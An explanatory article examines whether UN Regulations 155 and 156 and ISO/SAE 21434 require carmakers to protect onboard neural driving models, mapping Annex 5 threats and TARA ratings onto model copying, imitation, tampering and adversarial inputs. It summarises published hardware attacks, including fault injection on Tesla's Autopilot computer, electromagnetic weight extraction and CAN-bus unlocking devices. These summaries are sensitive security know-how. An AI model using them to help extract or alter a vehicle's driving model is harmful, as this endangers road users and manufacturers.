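# Vehicle cybersecurity regulation and the protection of onboard driving models

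## What is stored in a car's driving computer, and who sets its security rules?

Vehicle cybersecurity regulation is the set of rules carmakers follow to protect a vehicle's computers and software from attack. There are three main international documents. UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) covers cybersecurity and how manufacturers manage it. UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) covers software updates and how manufacturers manage them. ISO/SAE 21434 is an engineering standard with a method for finding and rating cybersecurity risks.

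Many new cars also carry a driving model, a trained neural network that perceives the surroundings, plans the car's movement, or does both. It is stored on an electronic control unit (ECU), one of the car's computers, so every buyer receives a copy of the model, which someone could try to extract or change. Whether the three documents require manufacturers to protect against this depends on what exactly is on the ECU and what someone could do with it.

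### From the camera to the brakes

*To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, divides driving software into four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. As a car approaches a stop sign, its cameras record images as grids of numbers. Software filters and synchronises the images and merges them with readings from radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) if the car has either. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) treats this clean-up as a separate stage. A perception network then turns the numbers into a description of the road: a stop sign forty metres ahead, a cyclist on the right, lane markings on both sides. Other software tracks the cyclist from frame to frame and predicts where the cyclist will go next.

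Planning starts from those predictions, a map and the car's own position. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into path planning (how to get from here to the destination), behaviour planning (whether to stop, yield or overtake) and motion planning (the precise movement). In systems built from separate modules, path planning relies mostly on hand-written rules, and behaviour planning often uses probabilistic models that evaluate each action against several ways the traffic might develop. Some cars therefore have a learned perception network and a planner with no learned components, while others also have a planning network.

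Control is the last step, where the plan becomes commands to the steering, brakes and accelerator. BSI, the German federal cybersecurity agency, notes in *Automated driving as an AI application area* that an AI system can control these parts directly or pass its output through conventional software first. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues show that Tesla's Autopilot computer receives camera feeds and connects to the steering and braking over the CAN bus, the network on which a car's ECUs exchange messages.

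*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with using separate modules. Engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and the planner may receive a late, simplified summary that leaves out much of the original sensor data. End-to-end models are meant to address these problems. Engineers train the whole chain, from sensor data to planned path, to improve the final driving behaviour. The earliest models went straight from camera image to steering angle. Most current ones keep recognisable parts inside. For example, UniAD, an influential research design, still detects, tracks, maps and predicts, but it learns all of these to improve the plan. Outside research, comma.ai has shipped end-to-end models in its driver-assistance software since 2021, according to its release notes for *openpilot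 0.11*.

An end-to-end car's driving skill is easier to steal than a modular car's because much more of it is stored in one set of numbers. A modular car spreads the skill over several networks and a good deal of ordinary code.

### What is on the computer

Those numbers are the weights. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by learned numbers, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function:

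y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, and training sets the w's and b. The network's structure is the number of neurons, which f they use and how they connect. Anyone who has both the weights and the structure can run a copy of the network.

The file in the car usually differs from the one produced by training, because engineers first compile the network with a tool such as Nvidia's TensorRT. The tool rewrites the network for one kind of chip, often rounding the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers so that it runs faster. The compiled file works only with that kind of chip and that version of the tool. This is probably only a mild inconvenience to someone who copies the file, since it still contains the weights, even if rounded, and another car of the same model would have a compatible chip.

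The compiled model depends on smaller files and surrounding code, which also matter for security. Configuration files set the order of the cameras, the image resolution and the meaning of each output. Calibration data record where each camera points, which differs slightly from car to car. The surrounding code prepares the images, interprets the outputs, applies any safety checks and starts the computer. If someone swaps the left and right cameras in a configuration file, the network will misjudge the road even if its weights are genuine.

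Tesla stores the weights apart from the rest. As Kühnapfel and colleagues describe it, the Autopilot computer downloads them from Tesla's servers as an encrypted file with a key of its own. (Their physical attack on the computer exposed that key, and they conclude that such attacks threaten Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights".)

Driving models in regulated safety systems do not train in the field, according to a UN working document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer has to check again and deliver as a controlled update under R156. The stored model stays the same between updates, so someone can copy it or compare it with the original.

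### Four attacks

Security engineers classify attacks by which of three standard properties they break. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that it works when needed. Four attacks on a driving model look similar but break different properties.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Property broken | Who suffers first |
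|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Obtains the weights and structure from the car's computer | Confidentiality of the model | The manufacturer |
| Imitation | Trains a substitute on the model's inputs and outputs | Confidentiality of the model | The manufacturer |
| Tampering | Alters or replaces the stored model, or the software that runs it | Integrity of the model | Road users |
| Adversarial input | Designs a sign, object or signal that an unaltered model misreads | Integrity of the output only | Road users |

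Copying and imitation are both forms of model extraction, which means obtaining a working copy of a model. Gupta and Passerone class extraction as a loss of confidentiality. To copy a model, an attacker has to get past whatever protects the storage and memory. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that an imitator needs only to send inputs and see the predictions, without access to the weights or the training data.

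*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on privacy in machine learning, lists five things an attacker needs to train a substitute that imitates a model: a model that answers queries, a way to make valid inputs, enough queries, visible outputs, and a computer for the training. A car's owner has the first and can get the second by driving around, and no remote server limits the number of queries. The main obstacle is the outputs. The same paper notes that imitation suffers when the attacker sees only heavily condensed outputs, and a steering command contains very little of the information a network extracts from eight camera images. Imitating how a car steers is therefore likely to be easier than reconstructing everything it perceives.

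Tampering is the attack most like ordinary software sabotage, and ordinary software defences apply to it. For example, a computer can check a file's digital signature before running it. That check does not stop adversarial inputs, because they leave the file and the model weights in it unchanged. BSI gives the example of a stop sign to which an attacker has added a small disturbance, so that the network reads it as a 100 km/h speed limit. One can call this a breach of integrity, since the driving function gives a false result, but a rule that protects the integrity of stored software will not automatically cover it.

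The last column of the table includes the word "first" because the harms spread to others. If a tampered car hits someone, its manufacturer has a problem too. Extraction can also create a danger on the road, because someone with a copy of the model can test thousands of altered signs at a desk before putting one up. Kühnapfel and colleagues include the search for adversarial attacks in what access to the Autopilot system makes possible, though they have independent analysts in mind. A company that treats model theft only as a loss of trade secrets misses part of the risk.

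### Why the owner is a difficult opponent

Most computer security assumes that an attacker connects over a network, where the defender can watch the traffic, block the attacker after too many tries, and patch the flaw overnight. A car's owner can remove its computer and keep trying to break into it offline, where the defender can do none of these things.

In a test on a single chip, Kühnapfel and colleagues tried 60,083 times to disturb the computer's start-up and succeeded 292 times, or about once in 206 attempts. At that rate, an intruder who was locked out after five tries would be very unlikely to succeed, but one making 33 attempts a second on a bench would succeed about every six seconds.

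Some attacks require physical possession of the device. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, assume an adversary with "unfettered physical control of the product" and name self-driving cars among the products that depend on neural networks. They recovered weights from Nvidia Jetson devices, small computers for running AI outside data centres, by measuring the electromagnetic field around the chip as it worked. The chip adds up the sum in the formula above piece by piece, and each partial sum leaks one or a few weights. This counts as copying because the attacker obtains the model's own weights, even without reading a stored file. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) puts the effort at around 15 million recordings over ten days, by an attacker who already knows the network's structure and can choose its inputs. Those conditions are demanding, and a Jetson board is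 not a production driving computer, but an owner, unlike a remote attacker, does have ten days alone with the device.

Hardware also stays in the car as long as the car lasts. *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, the abstract of a talk at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, describes an unpatchable flaw in the permanent start-up code of every Nvidia Tegra X2 chip. The speaker's exploit works on Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 computers, which contain that chip.

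Some owners want control that the manufacturer denies them. In October 2026 Seoul police referred 80 people to prosecutors for using unauthorised devices to switch on Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance package, and seized 21 of the devices, according to Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026). Some had built the device themselves from open-source plans. A ready-made one, which plugs into the CAN bus, costs about €500, according to Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access*. Neither report mentions copied or altered weights, but both are evidence that some owners have a motive to tamper with their cars and need little effort to do so once someone else has designed the device.

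Crash investigators have better reasons to open the computer. According to the abstract of an earlier talk, also from the Chaos Computer Club, Autopilot's security protects Tesla's code and models from competitors, but it also keeps investigators from getting camera recordings and sensor data.

A remote attacker still has one advantage in scale, because a flaw that can be exploited over the internet may work on every car at once. This matters a great deal for tampering, since an owner with physical access alters only one car. It matters much less for extraction, because an attacker needs only one car to copy the model if the whole fleet runs the same one.

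### Who writes the rules

R155 and R156 come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), in Geneva. Its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) administers three international agreements on motor vehicles, according to the United Nations' *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019). WP.29 leaves detailed work to working parties. The relevant one here is GRVA, which covers automated and connected vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29 created GRVA from an older group. Artificial intelligence is already part of GRVA's work and has its own item in UNECE's *Provisional agenda for the twenty-first session* (2024).

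The legal basis is the 1958 Agreement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Vehicle Regulations*, it began as a way to ease trade within Europe by having countries use the same technical requirements and accept one another's approvals. The current text (United Nations, 2016) defines type approval as a procedure in which a country's approval authority carries out the required checks and declares that a type of vehicle, equipment or part conforms to a given regulation. The manufacturer then certifies that each one it sells is identical to the approved type. The authority may appoint a technical service to test and inspect. If products do not meet the technical requirements and the problem is not fixed within three months (ordinarily six at most), the authority must suspend or withdraw the approval.

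Other countries that apply the regulation must accept the approval without further tests. A British approval therefore still counts toward whole-vehicle approval in the EU, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *UNECE Type Approval* confirms.

In the United States, by contrast, carmakers certify their own compliance and face lawsuits if they get it wrong (Fortune, 2025). R155 and R156 have no direct force there.

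Under the 1958 Agreement, a new UN regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, but any single party can decline to apply it. A party that does apply it must accept UN approvals, but may keep its own national rules as an alternative. Domestic law makes a regulation compulsory for carmakers. EU law includes UN regulations in its own approval system, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025), and R155 is a requirement. For ordinary cars, vans, lorries and buses, it became compulsory in the EU in July 2022 for new types and July 2024 for existing ones, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Great Britain followed for new types in June 2026, according to the security vendor VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

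Where the law requires R155, a manufacturer cannot sell a vehicle type without approval, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) allows authorities to approve only types that meet its requirements. Both R155 and R156 work by audit, which the Vehicle Certification Agency calls very different from conventional vehicle rules. R155 requires the manufacturer to run a cyber security management system (CSMS), and R156 requires a software update management system (SUMS). The authority examines these organisational processes and interviews the people who run them.

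Unlike R155, ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary. Its publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of engineers, and neither can stop anyone from selling a car. Manufacturers follow the standard because it is a convenient way to show an authority that their processes are sound. The Vehicle Certification Agency finds that R155's requirements map closely onto the standard and says that it can support R155's requirements for suppliers. WP.29 has also nudged manufacturers toward the standard by adopting an official interpretation of R155 that refers to it. GlobalAutoRegs shows that WP.29 updated this interpretation in 2022 to match the published version of the standard. A manufacturer may still satisfy R155 in another way, and one that follows ISO/SAE 21434 exactly still needs the authority's approval.

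## Does UN Regulation No. 155 require a driving model to be protected?

R155 never mentions driving models, but it requires manufacturers to consider the theft and alteration of the software and data in their cars, which include any driving model. Its requirements are much firmer on alteration than on copying. A manufacturer would have great difficulty getting approval if anyone with a laptop could install a rewritten model in its cars. If a determined owner could only read the model's weights, the manufacturer might well get approval by arguing that the risk was small.

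### One approval for the company, another for the car

Under R155, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system (CSMS) and then approval for the vehicle type before it can sell vehicles of that type.

To get the certificate, the manufacturer describes the system in documents sent to the approval authority and signs a declaration that it has the necessary processes and will maintain them. The authority or its technical service then checks the documents. Under paragraph 7.2 of UNECE's text, the manufacturer must have processes for finding risks to its vehicles, rating and treating those risks, testing security, keeping the assessment current, and watching for attacks and new vulnerabilities. These processes must cover development, production and a post-production phase, which lasts until no vehicle of the type is still running.

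A driving model may stay in a car for fifteen years, so the post-production phase matters a good deal, but its legal basis is not entirely clear. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked GRVA in May 2026 for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production ends, and asked what happens to vehicle safety if the manufacturer has closed down.

The certificate lasts three years at most. The authority may check the system at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. The manufacturer can then lose its vehicle approvals too. It must report at least once a year on what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. If someone published a method of extracting the weights from a car already on the road, the manufacturer would probably have to include it in that report.

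Paragraph 7.3 governs vehicle type approval. The manufacturer needs a valid certificate relevant to the vehicle type. It must also manage the risks from suppliers, assess the risks to this particular vehicle, protect against them, and test the protections. Any decision about a driving model's weights would appear in the documents from this stage, which describe the risks and explain how the manufacturer's measures address them. Outsiders are unlikely to see those documents, because UNECE requires authorities to keep manufacturers' know-how confidential.

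Different authorities can currently issue the certificate and the type approval. In September 2026 GRVA adopted a draft amendment that would require the same authority to issue both, and WP.29 is due to vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026).

### When the rules apply

R155 took effect in January 2021, but each market sets its own date for compliance.

| Market | New vehicle types | All new vehicles |
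|---|---|---|
| European Union | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| European Union, small series | July 2024 | July 2026 |
| Japan | July 2022, for models with over-the-air updates | July 2024 |
| Great Britain | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2027 |
| United States | No requirement | No requirement |

The main EU dates come from the legislation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and the small-series dates come from the Vehicle Certification Agency. The Japanese dates come from JAPIA (2022), Japan's association of car-parts makers. The United States does not recognise UN type approvals, as Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant* notes.

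Great Britain is still phasing in the regulation. The first deadline is already law, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025). The Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme* (2025) sets out later deadlines of June 2028 for vehicles that a second company finishes, such as a van built on another firm's chassis, and July 2029 for special-purpose vehicles. In the EU, motorcycles are to follow. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1455* (2025) ties their start date to that of the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products.

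British small-series cars and individually approved vehicles are exempt. Most respondents to the Department for Transport's consultation on this point supported the exemption, commonly because they thought the risks were minimal and the costs heavy for a small manufacturer. That reasoning is sound for tampering, since few cars means few potential victims, but weak for copying. If a small sports-car maker buys the same driving model that a supplier sells to a large manufacturer, a thief needs only one exempt car to copy it.

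Older designs also get some leniency. For cars, vans, lorries and buses type-approved before July 2024, a manufacturer that could show it had designed the vehicle too early to follow its CSMS had to show only that it had given cybersecurity adequate consideration during development. A manufacturer could also substitute another measure where one of R155's listed measures was technically impossible. Both concessions carry over when an authority extends the old approval. However, under UNECE's official interpretation, which Italy's approval authority repeats in its assessment criteria of July 2022, manufacturers should follow the normal rules "as much as possible" for later changes and explain any departure. A new driving model on an old vehicle platform may therefore have weaker hardware protection than the same model in a new design.

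### What the manufacturer has to assess

Paragraph 7.3.3 first requires the manufacturer to identify the vehicle's "critical elements". R155 does not define the term. According to UNECE's interpretation, these may be elements that contribute to safety, environmental protection or theft protection. They may also be parts that provide connectivity or are critical for sharing information, such as gateways, which pass messages between a car's internal networks. The manufacturer should be able to justify why it has or has not called an element critical.

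A driving model that can steer and brake contributes to safety on any reasonable reading, so a manufacturer would struggle to justify leaving it off the list. The cost of training the model is irrelevant, and a very expensive network that only recommended restaurants might not qualify. "Theft protection" presumably means protection against theft of the car.

The manufacturer must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, which covers the vehicle's individual elements and their interactions with one another and with systems outside the car. For a driving model, this should include the chip that stores the weights, the processor that runs the model, the cameras that supply its input and the server that delivers new versions. ISO/SAE 21434 provides the usual method for scoring the risks.

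In its assessment, the manufacturer must consider "all the threats" in Part A of Annex 5, and the authority must refuse approval if it has not. The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", which can include an attack that nobody had thought of when UNECE wrote the annex. But the manufacturer makes the first judgement about what is relevant, and an authority that has never heard of an attack is unlikely to ask about it.

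Paragraph 7.3.4 of R155 requires the manufacturer to protect the vehicle against the risks identified in its own assessment. The protections must be proportionate and include every measure in Parts B and C of Annex 5 that is relevant to those risks. If a listed measure is "not relevant or not sufficient", the manufacturer must put another appropriate one in place.

### Reading Annex 5 for a file of weights

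Part A of Annex 5 lists 30 threats, with 67 numbered examples of how they might arise. Part B lists mitigations inside the vehicle, and Part C lists those outside it, such as on company servers. Each mitigation has a number beginning with M. The table below applies them to a driving model. The rows and mitigations come from UNECE's text, and the last column is an inference from it.

| What an attacker does | Row in Annex 5 | Main mitigation | Fit with a driving model |
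|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the weights from the car | 19.1, extraction of proprietary software | M7, access control | Good, if weights count as software |
| Extracts the key that decrypts the weights | 19.3, extraction of keys | M11, controls on key storage, such as security modules | Direct |
| Changes, overwrites or erases the model over a communication channel | 5.1 to 5.5 | M7; for injected code, M10 (verify messages) and M6 (security by design) | Direct |
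| Delivers a false model as an update | 12.1 to 12.3 | M16, secure update procedures | Direct |
| Steals the software provider's keys to approve a false update | 12.4 | M11 | Direct |
| Replaces the software that controls the vehicle | 23.1 | M7 | Good |
| Changes the settings around the model | 25.1, configuration parameters | M7 | Good for settings, doubtful for weights |
| Opens files without permission | 7.2 | M8, system design and access control | Good |
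| Gains full control of the operating system | 9.1 | M9, preventing and detecting unauthorised access | Direct |
| Uses a debug port or developer password left in the product | 28.2 | M23, good development practice and adequate testing | Direct |
| Adds or swaps electronic hardware | 32.1 | M9 | Good for added devices, weaker on a bench |
| Takes a copy from a company server | 1.1 to 1.3 and 3.1 to 3.5 | M1, M2, M4, M5 and M8 | Good for servers that serve cars, doubtful for training computers |

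Row 19.1 is the most important one for copying. It describes the extraction of "copyright or proprietary software" from vehicle systems, with "product piracy" in brackets. There is a good case that this covers model weights, although R155 does not define software and a manufacturer could object that weights are only numbers. The row comes under the heading "Extraction of vehicle data/code", M7 protects "system data/code", and weights are either data or code. The word "proprietary" also lets a manufacturer treat the theft of weights as piracy without first settling whether copyright protects them.

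M7 requires manufacturers to apply "access control techniques and designs" and refers to OWASP for examples. OWASP is a non-profit organisation best known for its guidance on web application security. Much of what protects a web application's server does little for a driving model, because the defender controls the server, while an attacker may own the computer that runs the model.

For cryptographic keys, by contrast, M11 suggests a hardware security module (HSM), a protected part of a chip that stores and uses keys, ideally without ever releasing them to the rest of the computer. UNECE suggests no specific hardware for proprietary software. This difference matters less if the manufacturer encrypts the weights, because a thief then needs the key, which row 19.3 covers. The attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer showed that encryption doesn't protect the weights from someone who can get the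 key.

Even a perfectly protected key does not fully protect the weights, because the computer has to decrypt them to run the network. *BarraCUDA* shows that weights can be read from a chip's electromagnetic field without asking the computer for access, so ordinary access control would not stop the attack. Row 7.1 mentions "interfering radiations", but its mitigation, M12, covers only confidential data sent to or from the vehicle. A manufacturer that took this attack seriously would have to conclude that M7 was "not sufficient" and find something better. Imitation fits the list even less well, because someone who records the camera images and how the car steers has not extracted any stored software.

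Annex 5 contains more rows and more specific measures against alteration. A vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives, and manufacturers must use secure procedures for updates, whether over the air or by cable in a garage. (R156 adds further rules on updates.) Rows 5.1 to 5.5 apply only to communication channels, so they may not cover an owner who removes the storage chip and writes to it directly. Row 23.1 covers this case because it applies to the fabrication of vehicle control software by any route.

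Row 6.3 describes an attacker who replays old messages to make an ECU go back to an earlier version of its software. For a driving model, this could restore a version with a known flaw. The old file would still carry the manufacturer's genuine signature, so checking the signature alone would not reveal the downgrade.

Row 25.1 concerns changes to the "configuration parameters" of a vehicle's key functions. UNECE's examples are brake data and the airbag deployment threshold, which are settings that an engineer chose. The row therefore fits the file that sets the order of the cameras better than the network's weights, even though machine-learning engineers often call weights "parameters".

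Annex 5 also lists the effects that a threat analysis has to consider, including a breach of data confidentiality and software altered without affecting how the vehicle operates. A manufacturer's analysis therefore has to cover the copying of a driving model, even though this changes nothing in the car, and alterations to the model that leave the car driving normally.

#### The owner as attacker

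The annex lists most of the physical routes to a driving model. Row 28.2 covers debug ports and JTAG ports, which engineers use to test and program chips and which an intruder can sometimes use to read memory. Row 32.1 includes unauthorised hardware that sits between two parts of the car and changes the messages passing between them. Some Tesla owners have plugged this kind of device into the CAN bus to switch on Full Self-Driving.

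The annex has less on what an owner can do with a car's computer at home. Its rows refer to the owner twice, once as an "innocent victim" tricked into loading malware and once as someone whose private information needs protection. UNECE cannot have assumed that all owners are innocent, because row 20.4 covers falsified mileage, a fraud that mainly benefits the seller. Still, M9 requires measures to "prevent and detect" unauthorised access, and detection loses most of its usefulness once the computer is on a bench with no connection to the manufacturer.

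M8 comes closest to requiring that an attacker fail. Under M8, the system's design and its access control "should" keep unauthorised "personnel" away from personal data and from any data critical to the system. A driving model's weights are arguably system-critical. But "should" is weaker than the "shall" in most of the other mitigations, and "personnel" doesn't naturally describe a car's owner. An authority could reasonably interpret M8 as a strong requirement to prevent unauthorised reading of the weights file, though a manufacturer could dispute this.

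#### Copies outside the car

A thief might prefer the copy of the model on a company server, since engineers may not yet have rounded its weights or tied it to one kind of chip. Threat 1 covers the use of servers to attack vehicles or extract data, and threat 3 covers the loss of vehicle-related data from them. The examples include dishonest staff, intrusion over the internet, physical access with a USB stick, and accidental sharing.

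UNECE groups these threats under the heading of servers "related to vehicles in the field". That description covers the server from which cars download their weights, but may not cover a computing cluster that trains next year's model and never communicates with a car. A careful manufacturer would include the cluster anyway, because the CSMS has to cover development, but it is less certain that the duty to address each row applies to it. The United Kingdom evidently saw a related problem in September 2025, when it proposed an amendment to close two gaps in R155, one of them software development, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2025).

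### Does R155 really cover models?

Someone arguing that R155 does not cover model theft would probably start with UNECE's definition of cyber security as the protection of "road vehicles and their functions" against cyber threats to their electrical and electronic parts. Copying a model does not change the car or its functions. On this view, the theft of weights is a matter for trade-secret law rather than vehicle regulation.

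Row 19.1 is hard to reconcile with that argument. Pirating a car's brake software also leaves the brakes working, yet UNECE listed piracy and attached a mitigation to it. If the definition excluded every theft that left the vehicle unharmed, the row would have almost no purpose.

The definition of risk also supports the view that R155 covers driving models. A risk is the potential for a threat to exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and so harm "the organization or ... an individual". A carmaker is harmed as an organisation if a competitor runs a stolen copy of its model, even if nobody is in danger. However, UNECE does not specify which organisation it means, so it is unclear whether a carmaker must count the losses of a supplier that trained the model and licensed it to the carmaker. The supplier may lose far more from the theft than the carmaker does.

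A second objection is that R155 does not mention neural networks, weights or machine learning. This is weak evidence by itself, because the annex describes kinds of attack and mentions specific software only as examples. It does not mention lane-keeping software either, but nobody would conclude that the regulation leaves that software unprotected. The omission probably still matters in practice, because an assessor can check a car's conventional software against row 19.1 and find it satisfactory without asking where the weights are.

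The text of R155 supports reading it as covering both theft and alteration of a driving model. Nothing in it calls for protecting the model's weights more than other proprietary software. How much protection R155 provides in practice depends on how strong the access control in M7 has to be.

### Considering a threat and defeating it

R155 strictly requires manufacturers to consider each threat in Annex 5, but gives them much more flexibility in whether and how they mitigate it. Under UNECE's interpretation, a manufacturer that has considered a threat may rate it "not relevant" or its risk "negligible", and may argue that a negligible risk needs no mitigation. It may also use a measure that is not in the annex if it gives reasons, so that manufacturers can adopt new defences.

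Suppose a manufacturer signs its weights file but does not encrypt it. The car's computer checks the signature at every start and will not run a file that someone has changed. This is a serious defence against tampering, and the manufacturer can present it as evidence for many of the rows on alteration. It does not prevent copying, because a signature does not hide the file's contents.

The manufacturer still has to address row 19.1. It might argue that the operating system denies ordinary users access to the file, and that this access control arguably meets M7. Or it might rate the risk as negligible because a copy is of little use without the same chip, cameras and surrounding software. An authority could accept either argument. It could also reply that an owner can remove the storage chip and read it without going through the operating system, or that a thief could use the copy to search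 for inputs that cause errors in every car in the fleet. The second reply is harder to dismiss because it means that copying the model could endanger people on the road as well as cause a commercial loss.

The text of R155 contains no criteria for settling the dispute. M7 does not specify how long the protection should withstand an attack, how much equipment the attacker is assumed to have, or whether the attacker owns the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's expert told GRVA in May 2022 that R155's lack of pass/fail criteria had made it difficult to draft a Chinese national standard based on it. Each authority sets its own minimum performance levels and has to share them with the other authorities, which may comment. That should make practice more consistent over time, but the regulation itself still does not specify how strong access control must be.

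This flexibility has some merits. A 2020 rule requiring a particular encryption method for every proprietary file might be outdated by now, or might have forced the maker of a simple trailer to protect software that nobody wants to steal. UNECE's approach lets a manufacturer spend more on protecting a valuable driving model than on the window-control software. It works only if the manufacturer judges the value and the danger honestly, or if the authority knows enough to challenge that judgment.

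UNECE requires authorities to refuse approval if the manufacturer has not protected the vehicle against risks that its own assessment identified, has not tested its protections sufficiently, or has not supplied enough information to judge the vehicle's security. A manufacturer that rated the theft of its model's weights as a high risk and then left the file readable should fail. This gives manufacturers an incentive to understate the risk, because one that rated the same theft as negligible would get approval more easily, at least until somebody questioned the rating.

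Paragraph 7.3.8 indirectly sets a technical standard by requiring any cryptographic modules a manufacturer uses for R155 to follow "consensus standards", unless the manufacturer can justify an alternative. The paragraph does not require encryption, but a manufacturer that encrypts its model's weights as a protection under R155 must meet this requirement.

### How the list can grow

UNECE has amended R155 three times, and the third supplement took effect in January 2025. None of the changes added anything about driving models. But a recent British proposal shows how a new kind of threat can be added to Annex 5.

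The proposal concerns companies that operate automated vehicles they did not build, such as a taxi firm with a driverless fleet. R155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but an operator is a customer. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) summarises the UK's slides of 20 April 2026, which give the example of an operator under cyberattack whose systems send unauthorised requests to its vehicles. UN rules for automated driving allow someone to switch the driving system off remotely, so such a request could have serious consequences. The UK wants manufacturers to identify the risks that operators create and to tell operators what minimum security their workstations need.

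Its draft amendment would add these risks to Part A of the annex and matching mitigations to the part on communication channels. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the threats include injected code and the manipulation, overwriting and erasure of code and data in the vehicle. If UNECE adopted the change, a manufacturer would have to consider an operator's workstation as a possible route for tampering with a driving model. The proposal offers less protection against copying, even though a fleet operator has physical possession of hundreds of cars and could remove a computer from any of them.

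The UN's working group on cybersecurity and software updates considered the proposal at its April session. At its next meeting, which ended on 1 July, it concluded that the proposal needed further development, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The group did not discuss the proposal on 3 September, but GlobalAutoRegs records that the group invited members to consider a general refresh of Annex 5. Later that month, GRVA adopted amendments to R155 that go to a vote in March 2027. They deal with the regulation's scope and the choice of approval authority, so addressing operator risks will require a later amendment.

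A country could propose a row on model weights in the same way, and the proposal would go through the working group and GRVA to a vote at WP.29. The general refresh would be an obvious time to add one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group would continue working until November 2029 under its draft terms of reference. None of the R155 proposals from spring 2026 that GlobalAutoRegs summarises mentions neural networks.

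## How does ISO/SAE 21434 rate the theft or alteration of a model?

The threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434 usually gives the alteration of a driving model a high risk value, because it could cause a crash. It can give theft of the same model the lowest risk value, however easy the theft is, unless the manufacturer chooses to count its own losses.

### From a headlamp to a risk value

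A TARA starts with an item, which the standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines as one or more components that perform a function of the whole vehicle, such as braking. For a driving model, the item would probably be the whole automated driving function: the cameras, the driving computer, its software, and the connections to the steering and brakes.

The analyst then lists the item's assets, the harm that compromising them could cause, and the ways someone could do it. The standard's own example is a headlamp that dims automatically for oncoming cars. The table includes that example, taken from *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026), and an invented one for a driving model.

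| Step | Headlamp | Driving model |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The message that switches the lamp on or off (its integrity) | The stored weights (their integrity) |
| Damage scenario | The lamp goes out at night and the car hits a tree | The car ignores a stop sign and hits a cyclist |
| Threat scenario | Someone forges the message | Someone replaces the weights |
| Attack path | Break into the navigation ECU over Bluetooth, then send false signals through the gateway to the lamp's switch | Get around the signature check, then write a new file to the storage chip |

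The damage scenario describes the harm, the threat scenario describes its cause, and the attack path lists the actions an attacker takes. One threat scenario can have several attack paths. For example, an attacker might also replace the weights by sending the car a false update.

The analyst rates the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The analyst also rates the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high, where "high" means the attack is easy. A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.

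| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the headlamp example, the crash is severe and the forgery has medium feasibility, so the risk is 4. The matrix is an example from an annex, and a manufacturer may use a different one. The annex also offers a formula, R = 1 + I × F, where I and F are numbers for impact and feasibility. For a severe impact with high feasibility, I × F is 4, so the risk is again 5.

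The last step is to decide how to treat the risk. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists four options: avoidance, mitigation, sharing and acceptance. A manufacturer worried about its model's weights could drop the feature that exposes them, encrypt them, agree with a supplier on who bears the loss, or accept the risk. If it shares or accepts the risk, it can give its reasons in a document called a cybersecurity claim. The standard does not prescribe any technology, so a manufacturer can follow it without encrypting anything.

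### Does theft harm anyone who counts?

ISO/SAE 21434 defines an asset as an "object that has value, or contributes to value". A driving model fits that wording and may be the most valuable thing in the car. But a note to the definition adds that an asset has at least one property, such as confidentiality or integrity, whose compromise can lead to a damage scenario, defined as an "adverse consequence involving a vehicle or vehicle function and affecting a road user".

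The integrity of a model meets this test easily, since altered weights can make a car hit someone. Confidentiality is harder. If a rival copies the weights and sells a similar system, every car drives exactly as before and the loss falls on the manufacturer. The standard's examples of road users are passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, motorists and vehicle owners, and a carmaker is none of these once it has sold the car. (A robotaxi company that owns both its cars and its model might count as a vehicle owner, although "person who uses a road" is an odd description of a company.)

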